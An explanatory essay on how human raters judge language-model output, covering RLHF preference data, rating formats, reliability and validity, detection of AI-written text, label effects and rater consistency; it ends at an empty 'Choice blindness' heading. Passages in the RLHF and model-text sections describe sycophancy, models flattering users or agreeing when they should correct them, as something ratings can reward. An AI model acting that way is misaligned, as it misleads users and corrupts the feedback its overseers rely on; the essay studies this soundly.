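# How reliable human raters are on text unlike anything humans write

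## What do human raters measure, and when is a rating valid?

In human evaluation of language models, people called raters read what a model has written and judge how good it is. Raters include paid annotators, specialists such as practising lawyers, and members of the public who vote on pairs of chatbot answers. Developers use their judgments to train models, rank them against one another and decide whether a new version is ready for release. This assumes that people can tell better text from worse. But they learned to do so on text written by other people, and model output now differs from human writing in length, polish and tone. Some of it has no intended reader. Testing whether the skill carries over to model output requires being precise about what a rating is and what it is meant to measure.

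### Who the raters are and what depends on them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) breaks the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then show raters two or more of its outputs for the same prompt, record which one the raters prefer, and train a reward model on those choices. The reward model is usually a language model with a small added component that predicts, as a single number, how well people would like an answer. Finally, developers adjust the original model so that its outputs score higher. Because the reward model does the scoring in this last step, the habits of a limited group of raters influence a very large amount of text that none of them has read.

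Developers often hire these raters through data companies. Lambert says a typical contract runs for about six weeks with weekly deliveries, after the two sides have agreed on detailed written instructions. He says the buyer expects to discard a larger share of the early batches than of later ones. The argument for buying comparisons rather than hand-written answers is that people find it far easier to recognise the better of two answers than to write a good one.

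Public leaderboards rely on users to compare models. Visitors to Arena type their own prompt, receive answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site reveals the names only after the vote, and votes on named models do not count towards the ranking. Companies also enter unreleased models under codenames, so the votes can influence which version a company releases. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a chat application that occasionally interrupts users' ordinary conversations with a comparison, which they may decline before they see either answer. The HUMAINE leaderboard recruits a demographically representative pool of raters and hides the models' names, according to Bhatia's *GPT-5.6 joins the HUMAINE leaderboard* (2026).

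The user who asked a question knows what they needed from the answer. A third-party annotator has to guess, but has less of a stake in the answer agreeing with the asker. Lambert lists as an open question whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the replies, since a separate judge might be less inclined to reward sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users when it should correct or doubt them.

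Companies also use ratings to help decide whether to release a model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two points at which people judge a candidate version of ChatGPT. Internal experts first spend time talking to it, which staff informally call "vibe checks". The company then tries it with a small number of users and examines their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, their choices between paired answers and their patterns of use. Companies also publish human comparisons as evidence. Microsoft AI's launch announcement, *Introducing MAI Thinking 1*, reports that professional raters from the data company Surge compared models' answers on 1,276 tasks without knowing which model had written which.

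### Three rating formats

Most of these schemes use a pairwise choice, also called a preference judgment or comparative judgment, in which the rater reads two outputs and picks the better one. The rater may also record how much better it is. Lambert describes a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point scale with no midpoint, which forces a decision. Developers commonly keep only the winner when they train a reward model. A pairwise choice is quick to make, but it doesn't show how good either answer is. The chosen answer may be incorrect, since it only has to be clearer, safer or less wrong than the other.

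With numerical scores, raters judge one output at a time, often on a scale from 1 to 5. In Lambert's example, a 5 is an answer that is "correct, clear, and notably helpful" and a 2 is one that is partly correct but confusing or incomplete. Such a scale combines several qualities into one number, so a 3 can mean a correct answer that is poorly written or a well-written answer that leaves something out. Raters also differ in how readily they give a 5. The thumbs-up button is the same format with only two points.

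With a rubric, the rater scores one output against a list of criteria fixed in advance. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used rubrics that legal experts had written for 30 tasks from commercial legal practice. These award points for structure, style and substance and subtract them for invented or irrelevant material. Unlike a bare preference, a completed rubric records why an output earned its score. But it limits the rater to what the rubric's author foresaw, so a lawyer cannot give credit for a shrewd piece of strategy that no criterion mentions. The scores on different criteria may also not be independent, because a rater's overall impression can influence all of them, a tendency known as the halo effect.

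The psychologist Louis Thurstone observed in 1927 that people compare two stimuli more reliably than they assign an absolute value to one. This supports using pairwise choice to make raters more consistent, but a format can do that without making them more accurate.

### From choices to scores

A pile of pairwise choices is not yet a ranking or a training signal. The standard tool for the conversion is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every competitor a score and lets the difference between two scores set the chance of winning. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, then

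P(A beats B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

If the scores are equal, A has a 50% chance of winning. If A leads by 0.5, e^−0.5 is about 0.61, so A's chance is 1 / 1.61, or about 62%. A lead of 2 raises it to 88%.

Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable. When developers train a reward model, they calculate a penalty for each pair, equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the answer the rater chose. The penalty is 0.47 if the reward model scores the chosen answer 0.5 higher than the other answer, and 0.97 if it scores it 0.5 lower. Training lowers the average penalty over many thousands of pairs.

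The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction. A score therefore does not measure whether an answer is good in absolute terms, and the scores of two false answers can differ by 0.5 just as those of two true answers can.

Leaderboards use the same arithmetic on a different scale. In the Arena ranking for 16–22 November 2026, reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *AI大模型周榜* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527 points and Google's Gemini 4 Neon was third with 1513. Under the usual convention for Elo ratings, the system chess players use, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, so a 14-point lead gives the leader about 52% of the votes between the two, excluding ties. IT之家 cautions that the ranking reflects users' subjective preferences and is not an absolute test of ability. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the ranking code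 Arena published under its earlier name, can also add features such as length and bold text to the statistical model, an adjustment known as style control.

A 62% chance that a rater picks A could mean that 62 people in 100 firmly prefer A, or that a single undecided person would pick A 62 times out of 100. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the common reading is that each pair has one stable probability and every recorded choice is a noisy sample of it. On that reading, enough choices will average out the noise, but whether they do depends on the kind of error raters make.

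### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistently raters give the same judgment, across different raters or across occasions with the same rater. The plain percentage of agreement overstates it, because two people tossing coins will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement above chance and divides it by the most that could have been achieved above chance:

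kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters judge the same 100 pairs of answers, each picks the left-hand answer half the time, and they agree on 70 pairs. They would agree on 50% by chance, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.4, meaning their agreement is two-fifths of the way from chance to perfect. The correction for chance is larger when one verdict dominates. If both raters accept 90% of the answers they see, they would agree on 82% by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so an agreement rate of 85% gives a kappa of only 0.17.

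If both raters always pick the longer answer, they agree on every pair, so kappa is 1, and they would make the same choices if they repeated the exercise a month later. But if the shorter answer is correct in 40 of the 100 pairs, both raters are wrong on those 40.

These two lack validity, the extent to which a judgment reflects what it is meant to measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025) links reliability to random error, which makes repeated measurements disagree, and validity to systematic error, or bias. Hiring more raters, the usual remedy, reduces random error but not a bias the raters share. Suppose three raters are each right 70% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is right 78% of the time, and adding more raters would raise that figure. If their mistakes all come from a shared preference for long answers, the majority is still right only 70% of the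 time, and adding more raters with the same preference would not improve it.

Validity also depends on what the rating is meant to measure. A vote on Arena is close to valid by definition as a record of what one visitor preferred at that moment. Its validity is less certain as evidence that the winning answer was more accurate. The word "helpful", which appears in many annotation instructions, is also ambiguous. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, borrow a distinction from psychological testing between a construct, the quality to be measured, and an indicator, the response collected. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third easy to act on. Each can rate consistently from month to month while measuring a different construct, so checking each annotator's consistency will not reveal the difference.

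According to Ghafouri and colleagues, for ratings to be a reasonable measure of preference, annotators must share an understanding of what they are evaluating and hold views that persist over time and context, and the interface must capture those views without distorting them. A choice between a clear answer and a garbled one plausibly meets these conditions. Judgments of political neutrality or emotional support are much more doubtful, since people may have no settled view before they are asked to give a rating.

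### How researchers test validity

Testing whether ratings track quality requires a separate measure of quality, which is difficult to obtain. Yang and colleagues describe this problem as circular, because each rating method defines quality in its own way and so cannot be the standard for judging a rival method. Agreement between raters does not solve the problem, because raters can agree by relying on the same surface cues.

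One way to test whether ratings are valid is to compare them with gold labels, which are answers already established by a stronger method than the rating being tested. Gold labels can come from an exam key, a program that runs the code being rated, or a panel of specialists with more time and better references. They let researchers count how often raters accept wrong answers separately from how often they reject correct ones. Suppose raters see 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, and accept 90 of the correct ones and 40 of the wrong ones. They have judged 150 of 200 answers correctly, so their accuracy is 75%. Their false positive rate, the share of wrong answers they accept, is 40%. A stricter group that accepts 75 of the correct answers and 25 of the wrong ones has the same accuracy but a false positive rate of 25%. The difference matters in training, where every wrong answer that raters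 accept earns a reward. Pairwise choices alone cannot give a false positive rate, because the rater never says whether either answer is acceptable.

Gold labels are scarce in the fields where developers most need human judgment. Yang and colleagues reject case outcomes as gold labels for legal briefs, because a strong brief may lose on bad facts and a weak one may win when the law clearly favours its side. A rating method that predicted outcomes well might be responding to the facts of the case rather than the quality of the brief.

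In their own study, they instead built outputs to differ in a known way and tested whether raters could recover the difference. For each legal task, they had one model, Claude Opus 4.6, produce work at three levels, labelled excellent, good and intermediate. A hidden instruction set the level on six qualities, including precision, completeness and the handling of ambiguity. An attorney with more than 30 years of experience reviewed several ways of creating the differences and judged that this one resembled the variation in junior lawyers' work. The test isn't circular, because the intended order comes from the instructions rather than from ratings. But the researchers must still show that the outputs differed as instructed. The instruction may also change things that nobody intended. In this case the better outputs tended to be longer, so a rater who only compared lengths could have recovered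 part of the intended order.

To separate the effects of features that occur together, an experimenter can change one and hold the rest fixed. For example, they can put an answer's key phrases in bold and show the two versions to different raters. If the words are identical, any gap in the ratings comes from the bold type. Length is harder to isolate, because an answer normally becomes longer by saying more. Yang and colleagues regenerated the lower-quality output of a pair to reverse which of the two was longer, then asked annotators who had taken part before to judge the new pairs. Even a clean experiment shows only that raters respond to a feature. Calling the response a mistake requires an argument that the feature has no bearing on quality. In legal work, length may have some bearing, since edge cases and careful reasoning take up space.

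### How model text departs from human writing

Readers notice the polish of model-written text first. Spelling and grammar are nearly always correct, and the structure is tidy whether or not the content is sound. Models also write at length and format heavily. Lambert compares two answers to a question about sleeping better. An early model wrote a single sentence about regular hours, caffeine and a dark bedroom, while a modern one gave a stated goal, a numbered list for tonight, bullet points for daily habits and a closing rule of thumb. Both may be good advice, but the second gives a rater far more to check and to be impressed by. Such text can also pack several claims into a line, any of which could be false without making the line read less smoothly.

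Model text also differs from human writing in tone. A blunt friend might tell someone panicking the night before a presentation to practise and stop overthinking it, while the warmer reply in Lambert's example first acknowledges that the situation sounds stressful. Such warmth can turn into agreeing with whatever the user believes, which few human advisers do so consistently. Models also produce text that the reader could not have written and cannot check, such as a proof, a contract clause or a drug interaction summary. Human experts do this as well, but they are usually identifiable and have qualifications and a reputation to lose.

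Some model text is not written for a reader. One example is a reasoning trace, the intermediate text that a model generates before its final answer. If developers reward only the correctness of the final answer, nothing in the training pushes the trace to be clear, or even to show faithfully how the model reached that answer. People may still read the trace as they would a colleague's working notes.

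Habits learned from reading human authors mislead raters when they judge model text. Among people, fluent writing about a technical subject is some evidence of competence, because it is hard to write smoothly about something one does not understand. Suppose that half of all human answers to a question are correct, and that 80% of the correct answers but only 40% of the wrong ones are fluent. A fluent answer then has a 67% chance of being correct. Now suppose that a model is also right half the time but writes fluently in 98% of cases, whether it is right or wrong. Its fluent answers have only a 50% chance of being correct, so a reader who judges them as if a person had written them will overrate them by 17 percentage points. Readers who share this habit will make the same error, so they will agree with one another even though they are wrong.

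Judging correctness by fluency can also lead a rater to mark down correct but awkward text because a human expert would have written it better. How often either error happens can't be calculated from the arithmetic. A model may still write less fluently where it is uncertain, which would keep fluency somewhat useful as a cue, and people who read a lot of model text may learn new cues.

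## Can readers recognise model writing, and do they like it?

People who read a lot of model text learn to recognise it, and a few rarely make mistakes. This can affect ratings, because raters who think a model wrote an answer may score it differently from raters who think a person did. Most researchers have studied recognition by asking readers whether a person or a model wrote a text, and preference by asking which of two texts they like better, with or without authorship labels.

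### Who can tell model text from human text

In 2021, ordinary readers could barely tell model writing from human writing. For *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) paid 780 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to read five passages each and judge whether a person or a machine had written them. The passages came from stories, news articles and recipes, and stopped soon after 100 words. Workers were right 57.9% of the time when the machine was GPT-2, a model from 2019, but only 49.9% of the time when it was the much larger GPT-3, which is no better than chance. They were equally confident in both cases, answering "definitely" about half the time. The researchers then gave new groups of workers one of three kinds of brief training, and the best-performing group was right 55% of the time.

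Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks...*, got a very different result with a handful of freelancers. They first gave 60 articles to each of five people with mixed backgrounds. Half the articles came from American publications, and GPT-4o had written the other half from the same titles. Four of the five people either didn't use chatbots or didn't use them for writing. On average, these four flagged 57% of the model's articles as model-written, but also about 52% of the human ones. The fifth edited model-written text every day and got almost everything right.

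After one person stood out in a group of five, the researchers hired four more for their similar working background. All four did about as well, which makes it less likely that the first result was luck. The five frequent users caught 93% of GPT-4o's articles on average and wrongly flagged about 3% of the human ones. They went on to judge 300 articles in all, including some by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-pro, some that a model had paraphrased, and some that o1-pro had written with instructions to avoid detection. Their majority vote was wrong on one article. Nobody had trained them or told them which answers they had got wrong.

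In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025) set out to find the upper limit of human detection in other languages. Their 19 annotators were students and researchers in natural language processing, all native speakers of the language they judged and used to reading model output. They averaged 87.6% accuracy across 16 datasets in nine languages. Accuracy ranged from 100% on Russian news to about 50% on Arabic dialect tweets and Vietnamese Wikipedia articles. The researchers attribute the low scores to the shortness of tweets and the large amount of Wikipedia text in models' training data.

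Most of these annotators saw a human text and a model text side by side and picked the human one, which is easier than judging a text alone. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, a reader who judges 80% of single texts correctly would judge about 88% of pairs correctly. Russell and colleagues' freelancers judged articles one at a time, so their near-perfect vote is more impressive, though it covers only English non-fiction.

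Model text has not become easier for everyone to spot since 2021. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) gave Mechanical Turk workers pairs of texts, one written by a human and the other by GPT-4o, Claude 2 or Llama 3.1. The workers misidentified the human text about 50% of the time for rephrased encyclopaedia introductions and persuasive paragraphs, and 43% of the time for news summaries. Both this study and Russell and colleagues' used versions of GPT-4o from 2024, so a difference in the models cannot explain much of the gap between their results. Text length may explain some of it, since the summaries averaged about 40 words and Russell and colleagues' articles ran to as many as 1,000. The best explanation is experience of writing with these models, because Russell and colleagues' inexperienced readers did no better than guess on the same articles that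 the frequent users sorted almost perfectly.

Paid annotators who compare model answers all day are probably more like the frequent users than the casual crowd workers, although none of these studies tested such annotators. Voters on a public leaderboard will include both kinds of reader.

### What gives model text away

When Clark and colleagues coded a sample of their workers' explanations, they found nearly twice as many comments about form as about content. Workers drew opposite conclusions from the same feature, with some taking spelling mistakes as a sign of a human author and others as a sign of a machine. The inexperienced readers in Russell and colleagues' study made similar errors. They took any fancy word as a sign of a model, assumed that people write more grammatically than machines do, and flagged human articles as machine-written because the tone was neutral.

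The frequent users mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, citing words such as "testament" and "crucial" as signs of model writing. They mentioned sentence structure in 36%, including lists of exactly three items and claims that something is "not just" one thing but another. They also noticed quotations in which every speaker sounded alike. One of them noticed that models reuse the same invented names, and an Emily or a Sarah appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's. The five relied on different cues and so rarely made the same mistakes, which is why their vote was more accurate than most of them were individually.

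Wang and colleagues' annotators named some of the same signs, such as formulaic structure and uniformly positive emotion. They also noticed that human writers gave more names, dates and places, and that model text missed cultural and religious nuances in languages such as Arabic and Kazakh. Heavy formatting was another sign, though the researchers warn that human text may look plainer partly because of how people collected and converted it.

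These cues can go out of date. One of the five frequent users had caught 93% of the paraphrased GPT-4o articles but caught only 17% of o1-pro's and none of those o1-pro wrote to avoid detection. This reader had come to treat contractions and slang as signs of a human author, and o1-pro used both. When Wang and colleagues asked their annotators to write new prompts telling the models to be more specific and less formulaic, average accuracy fell from 87.6% to 72.5%.

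The models in all these experiments date from 2024 or earlier. In *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence up to October 2026 and found few comparable measurements for the newest releases. Some users still complain of routine praise and formulaic contrasts, while others report clearer prose. Wu, Li and colleagues also warn against judging who wrote a text from marker words alone, since people write "crucial" too. In Russell and colleagues' study, when readers mistook human writing for a model's, 31% of their explanations mentioned vocabulary.

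### What readers prefer when nobody names the author

Readers who don't know the source often like model prose at least as much as human prose. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) had GPT-3.5 improve passages from research papers published in 2022, using prompts that their colleagues and students had used, such as "Please polish the following text". Twenty researchers in the field then compared 200 original passages with their revisions, with two people judging each pair. The comparison mostly concerns the writing, because the model was revising a person's ideas rather than supplying its own.

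The researchers preferred the revisions for clarity and for how exciting they were to read. Miletić and Falk measured these preferences with Cohen's d, which here is the average preference divided by the spread of the ratings; by convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. It was 0.38 for clarity, 0.26 for excitement and only 0.12 for authenticity. The result for trustworthiness (0.10) could be due to chance. The gain in clarity is unsurprising because many of the prompts had asked for clearer text. Interviews with five of the raters afterwards are more informative. These raters generally spoke badly of model writing, even though the ratings as a whole had favoured it. They had guessed which version was the model's, but without much certainty.

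An earlier study found the same preference in poetry. In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry...*, Porter and Machery (2024) showed 1,634 people poems by well-known poets, including Shakespeare, Emily Dickinson and T. S. Eliot, mixed with imitations by ChatGPT 3.5. Participants correctly judged whether a poem was written by a person or by ChatGPT 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, because they tended to take the imitations for human work. In a second experiment with 696 people, participants who weren't told who wrote the poems rated the imitations more favourably than the real ones.

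Porter and Machery suggest that the imitations were simpler and easier to follow. Readers expected to like human poetry better, so they took their enjoyment as evidence of a human author and mistook the difficulty of the real poems for machine incoherence. Davis (2024), in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, had a much lower opinion of the imitations. If he is right, the ratings fairly reflected what the participants enjoyed but were a poor measure of the poems' quality.

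Wang and colleagues also asked ten annotators which texts they preferred. On Chinese questions and student essays, where the annotators could almost always identify the human text, they generally preferred it. On Russian and Arabic summaries and Arabic tweets, where they often could not identify it, they chose model text at least two-thirds of the time. Wang and colleagues suggest that people prefer human text when they recognise it and otherwise tend to prefer model text.

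The data don't fully support that reading. Annotators chose from one human text and two model texts, or rejected all three, so someone picking a text at random would have chosen a model's two-thirds of the time. The result for summaries and tweets is therefore consistent with having no preference. Annotators found the model's essays wordy, shallow and prone to lecturing. These traits made the essays easy to identify, but readers would dislike them whoever the author was. On a set of emotional questions, however, three of four annotators preferred the model's answers, partly because some of the human answers were mean-spirited.

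### What a label does

Zhu and colleagues measured the effect of labels directly by showing different groups of workers the same pairs of texts with no labels, correct labels, or swapped labels, which marked the human text as "AI Generated". The table gives the percentage of choices that went to the text a person actually wrote.

| Task | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
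| Rephrasing | 48.8 | 64.8 | 31.6 |
| News summaries | 45.0 | 60.8 | 23.5 |
| Persuasive writing | 48.9 | 63.7 | 31.6 |

Without labels, workers slightly preferred the model's text in all three tasks. With correct labels they clearly preferred the human text, and with swapped labels they clearly preferred the model's text, which they believed to be human. Zhu and colleagues describe the effect as a preference of over 30%, which is a relative figure. For rephrasing, the human text's share rose by 16 percentage points from 48.8%, an increase of about 33%. Comparing the two labelled conditions shows the label's effect more clearly. The same human paragraph won 65% of the time when labelled as human and 32% when labelled as the model's, while the unlabelled texts differed in popularity by only two or three points.

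*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General*) reports the largest set of experiments on labels, with 16 experiments on creative writing and 27,491 participants. The experiments kept the text constant and varied only what participants believed about its author. Learning of AI involvement lowered ratings by 6.2% on average, according to *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, an announcement from Berg's business school, Michigan Ross.

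*People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) reports several attempts to remove this penalty. The researchers varied the genre and the narrator, gave the program a name and a gender, and had participants read about how capable such systems are, but none of this reliably reduced the penalty. Asking people to judge coherence and logic rather than artistic merit made no difference either. Readers were just as harsh when they believed that a human author had used AI only as a tool. The factor that best accounted for the lower ratings was that readers found the work less authentic.

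A 6.2% drop can't be compared directly with the much larger swings in Zhu and colleagues' study, because the two figures are on different scales. Workers in that study chose between two texts with their labels side by side. When two texts are almost equally good, a slight dislike is enough to decide the choice, so a small change in liking can move a large share of votes.

It is also unclear how strongly readers dislike AI writing. Abel had 654 people read part of a short story labelled as human or AI-generated and measured how much money and work they would give to finish it. The AI label lowered their assessment of the story but did not affect how long they spent reading or how much they would give to read the rest, even among the 36% who said they valued human writing more. People who rate labelled text may therefore be partly reporting what they think they ought to prefer.

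### Do raters favour predictable text?

Labels cannot explain every preference for familiar writing, because raters who see no label may still favour it. Typicality bias is a proposed tendency of annotators to prefer familiar, predictable text to more unusual text of equal quality. Psychology experiments offer some support for it, having found that people like things more after repeated exposure and tend to judge statements as truer when they are easy to process.

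Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, tested for it in preference data. They needed a measure of how typical a response is, and took it from a base model, meaning a language model that has learned to predict a vast collection of text but has not yet been trained as an assistant. The higher the probability the base model gives to a response, the more typical it counts as. They then assumed that the score a rater's choices reveal has two main parts:

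score = true quality + α × log-probability under the base model + noise

If α is zero, typicality makes no difference. If α is above zero, raters will tend to prefer the more predictable of two equally good responses.

To hold quality fixed, the researchers used HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people had rated each response for correctness and, separately, for overall helpfulness. They collected 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. A Bradley–Terry regression showed that the more typical response in each pair tended to be rated more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5. If a response goes from one standard deviation less typical than the other to one standard deviation more typical, its predicted chance of being rated more helpful rises by 17 to 19 percentage points, for example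 from about 41% to 59%. When the researchers used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness, α was still between 0.46 and 0.49.

This is good evidence that raters' choices correlate with predictability, but weaker evidence that raters penalise text for being unfamiliar. One of two equally correct responses can still be clearer, more complete or better suited to the request, and a muddled sentence is both hard to predict and worse to read. Some of α may reflect sensible judgments about quality. The correctness ratings are also human judgments, so they can share the errors of the helpfulness ratings they are meant to correct.

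Zhang and colleagues also checked four other datasets and found that the preferred response was the more probable one in roughly 52% to 62% of pairs. They did not hold correctness fixed in this check. GPT-4 made the choices in one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, so those choices are not direct evidence of what people prefer.

The researchers proposed typicality bias to explain why trained assistants repeat themselves, for example by telling the same joke about coffee. When many answers are equally good, even a slight preference for familiar text decides which one annotators choose. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) accepts this claim about annotators, but reports that models trained to imitate example texts can end up either less or more varied than the examples, depending on the model and the data.

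*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, September 2026) seems at first to count against typicality bias. It tested whether training makes a judge prefer predictable stories, though its judges were language models, not people. At successive stages of training, models from two small open model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, wrote short stories and chose between pairs of stories by the other family. Training made the writing more predictable but hardly changed the judges' preferences. Measured by a base model from the other family, the trained OLMo-2 models' stories were 7% to 9% less surprising per word fragment than those from before training, and Zephyr's were 24% to 25% less surprising. On the question of which story was better, no trained judge's preference for the more predictable one grew by as much as one percentage point, although the data could not rule out growth of about five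 points on the most unequal pairs.

The result therefore does not contradict Zhang and colleagues' finding about human annotators. It shows that a preference found in people's ratings may be absent from a model used as a judge, at least in two families of small models. Nik Khah and Bahreini's measurements of the writing are more relevant to human raters. Trained models produce more conventional prose than untrained ones, as measured by the base model, so a human taste for predictable text should favour assistants' ordinary prose. That fits the poetry experiment, where readers who didn't know who had written the poems preferred the simpler imitations, and the poems they found strange were by human poets.

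Readers rate ordinary model prose lower when they believe a model wrote it, not simply because it differs from what people write. A label is enough to create that belief, even when it is false. Recognising a model's habits probably has the same effect, but this is much less certain, because the texts that readers recognise most easily may also be worse. To find out, researchers would need to give the same unlabelled texts to people who can recognise model writing and people who cannot, and compare their ratings. Readers may also give lower ratings to text that really is hard to follow, whoever wrote it.

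Raters' dislike of AI authorship affects some rating schemes more than others. If a rater knows that models wrote both answers in a pair and marks both down equally, the choice between them doesn't change. The dislike does affect results when raters compare a model's writing with a person's, or score a single output they believe a model wrote. It could also affect a comparison between two models if one's writing is easier to recognise as AI, since raters may then favour the other.

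## How stable are raters' judgments, and do raters know when they are right?

If a label can change which of two paragraphs readers prefer, the preference may not have been very firm. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported a similar problem in surveys, where people's answers on several political issues only weakly predicted their own later answers. Many of them seemed to have no opinion and answered anyway. Raters of model output may do the same, because the task requires them to choose.

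### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four kinds. A non-attitude is an answer with no preference behind it. A constructed preference is one the rater forms on the spot from whatever stands out, so different wording could produce a different answer. A measurement artifact comes from a failure of the task, such as a rater misunderstanding the scale or not reading the output. A genuine preference reflects something the rater values, although it may still waver. They would discard non-attitudes, redesign the questions that produce constructed preferences, fix the task where it fails, and train models on genuine preferences.

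They propose testing consistency to tell these apart. A researcher can show a rater the same item again later, reword it, reverse the order of two outputs, or check whether the rater's answers to related items fit together. Most preference datasets don't allow this, because the same person rarely sees an item twice. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore used two that do: PRISM, in which people scored chatbots' replies out of 100, and PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators scored how harmful various prompts were.

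In PRISM, the researchers found 683 pairs of near-identical items that the same person had rated. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 pairs, or 20%. The researchers then examined 44 of these conflicts in which the prompt, reply and model were identical, and classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person gave the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. A reader could see that reply as either balanced or evasive.

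These 44 cases are weak evidence of how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected them for their conflicting scores. The researchers also classified each case by their own reading of it. PRISM participants scored replies from up to four models to the same opening prompt, so a participant may have scored a plain greeting low because another model's greeting was better, which would be a reasonable comparison rather than a random answer.

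In PluriHarms, three pairs of prompts made the same request in different words. Annotators scored the two versions within 15 points 71% of the time, and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. Across all seven pairs the researchers examined, the two scores differed by at least 15 points 36% of the time, but four of those pairs differed in substance, so some of the gaps may be justified.

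When the researchers removed the least consistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. The removed annotators tended to be more lenient. The more consistent half gave harm scores averaging 13 points higher than the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only half that gap, or about 6.6 points, although the paper's abstract describes the full 13 points as the effect of filtering. The scale may also explain part of the link between consistency and higher scores, since an annotator who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

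They still expect judgments to be stable when one output is clearly better than the other, and they accept that a rater who picks A three times out of four has a weak preference worth recording.

### How often raters repeat their choices

Few researchers have asked people to judge the same pair of current models' answers twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) is an exception. Its participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Both answers in a pair came from the same model (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5), but only one drew on personal information about the participant. Ten people returned three days later and repeated 75 of the comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same answer as before 68% of the time.

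If each person has a usual favourite in every pair and picks it 80% of the time, they will make the same choice twice with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. The observed 68% is therefore consistent with people having real preferences and departing from them one time in five. The true departure rate could be lower, because a participant who switched to "about the same" on the second visit also counted as inconsistent.

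Participants repeated 74% of the choices they had first marked "much better" and 59% of those they had marked "slightly better". These figures come from only 46 and 29 comparisons, so the difference could be due to chance, but it fits evidence from larger samples of judgments. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), people changed about 10% to 18% of their answers to controversial moral scenarios, and did so more often when they had found the decision hard or taken longer over it.

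In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), 20 graduate students compared pairs of answers to 50 questions, and different students saw each pair in opposite orders. Their inconsistency score, where zero means perfect consistency, was 0.145 when the answers clearly differed in quality and 0.332 when they were similar. The score combines disagreement between people with the effects of order, so it doesn't measure how often one person would change their mind. Still, the results support Ghafouri and colleagues' expectation that clear differences produce steadier judgments.

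Some instability is normal whenever people report their views. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) reports on 200 people who answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart. They repeated 80% of their answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey, but only 58% of their answers to a personality questionnaire. These percentages aren't directly comparable with the 68%, because people are less likely to repeat an answer by chance when a question has more possible answers.

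People can also be consistent in their own judgments while disagreeing with one another. For *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), eight annotators scored how similar two model answers were on a five-point scale, then saw some pairs again in reverse order after at least 12 other items. They gave the same score in 16 to 19 of 24 repeats, depending on whether they were judging overall similarity, meaning or form, and their scores never changed by more than one point. Agreement between annotators was much weaker. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure like kappa that can handle many raters, was 0.33 for similarity of meaning and 0.61 for similarity of form. The repeats came within one session, so memory may have made the scores more consistent, and judging how alike two answers are may be easier than deciding which is better.

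Rewording the instructions seems to affect judgments less than rewording the item. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave ten experienced freelancers several versions of the same rating instructions and found that their judgments matched 78% of the time. They cite an earlier experiment in which paraphrased guidelines lowered agreement from a kappa of 0.81 to 0.72.

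### Choice blindness

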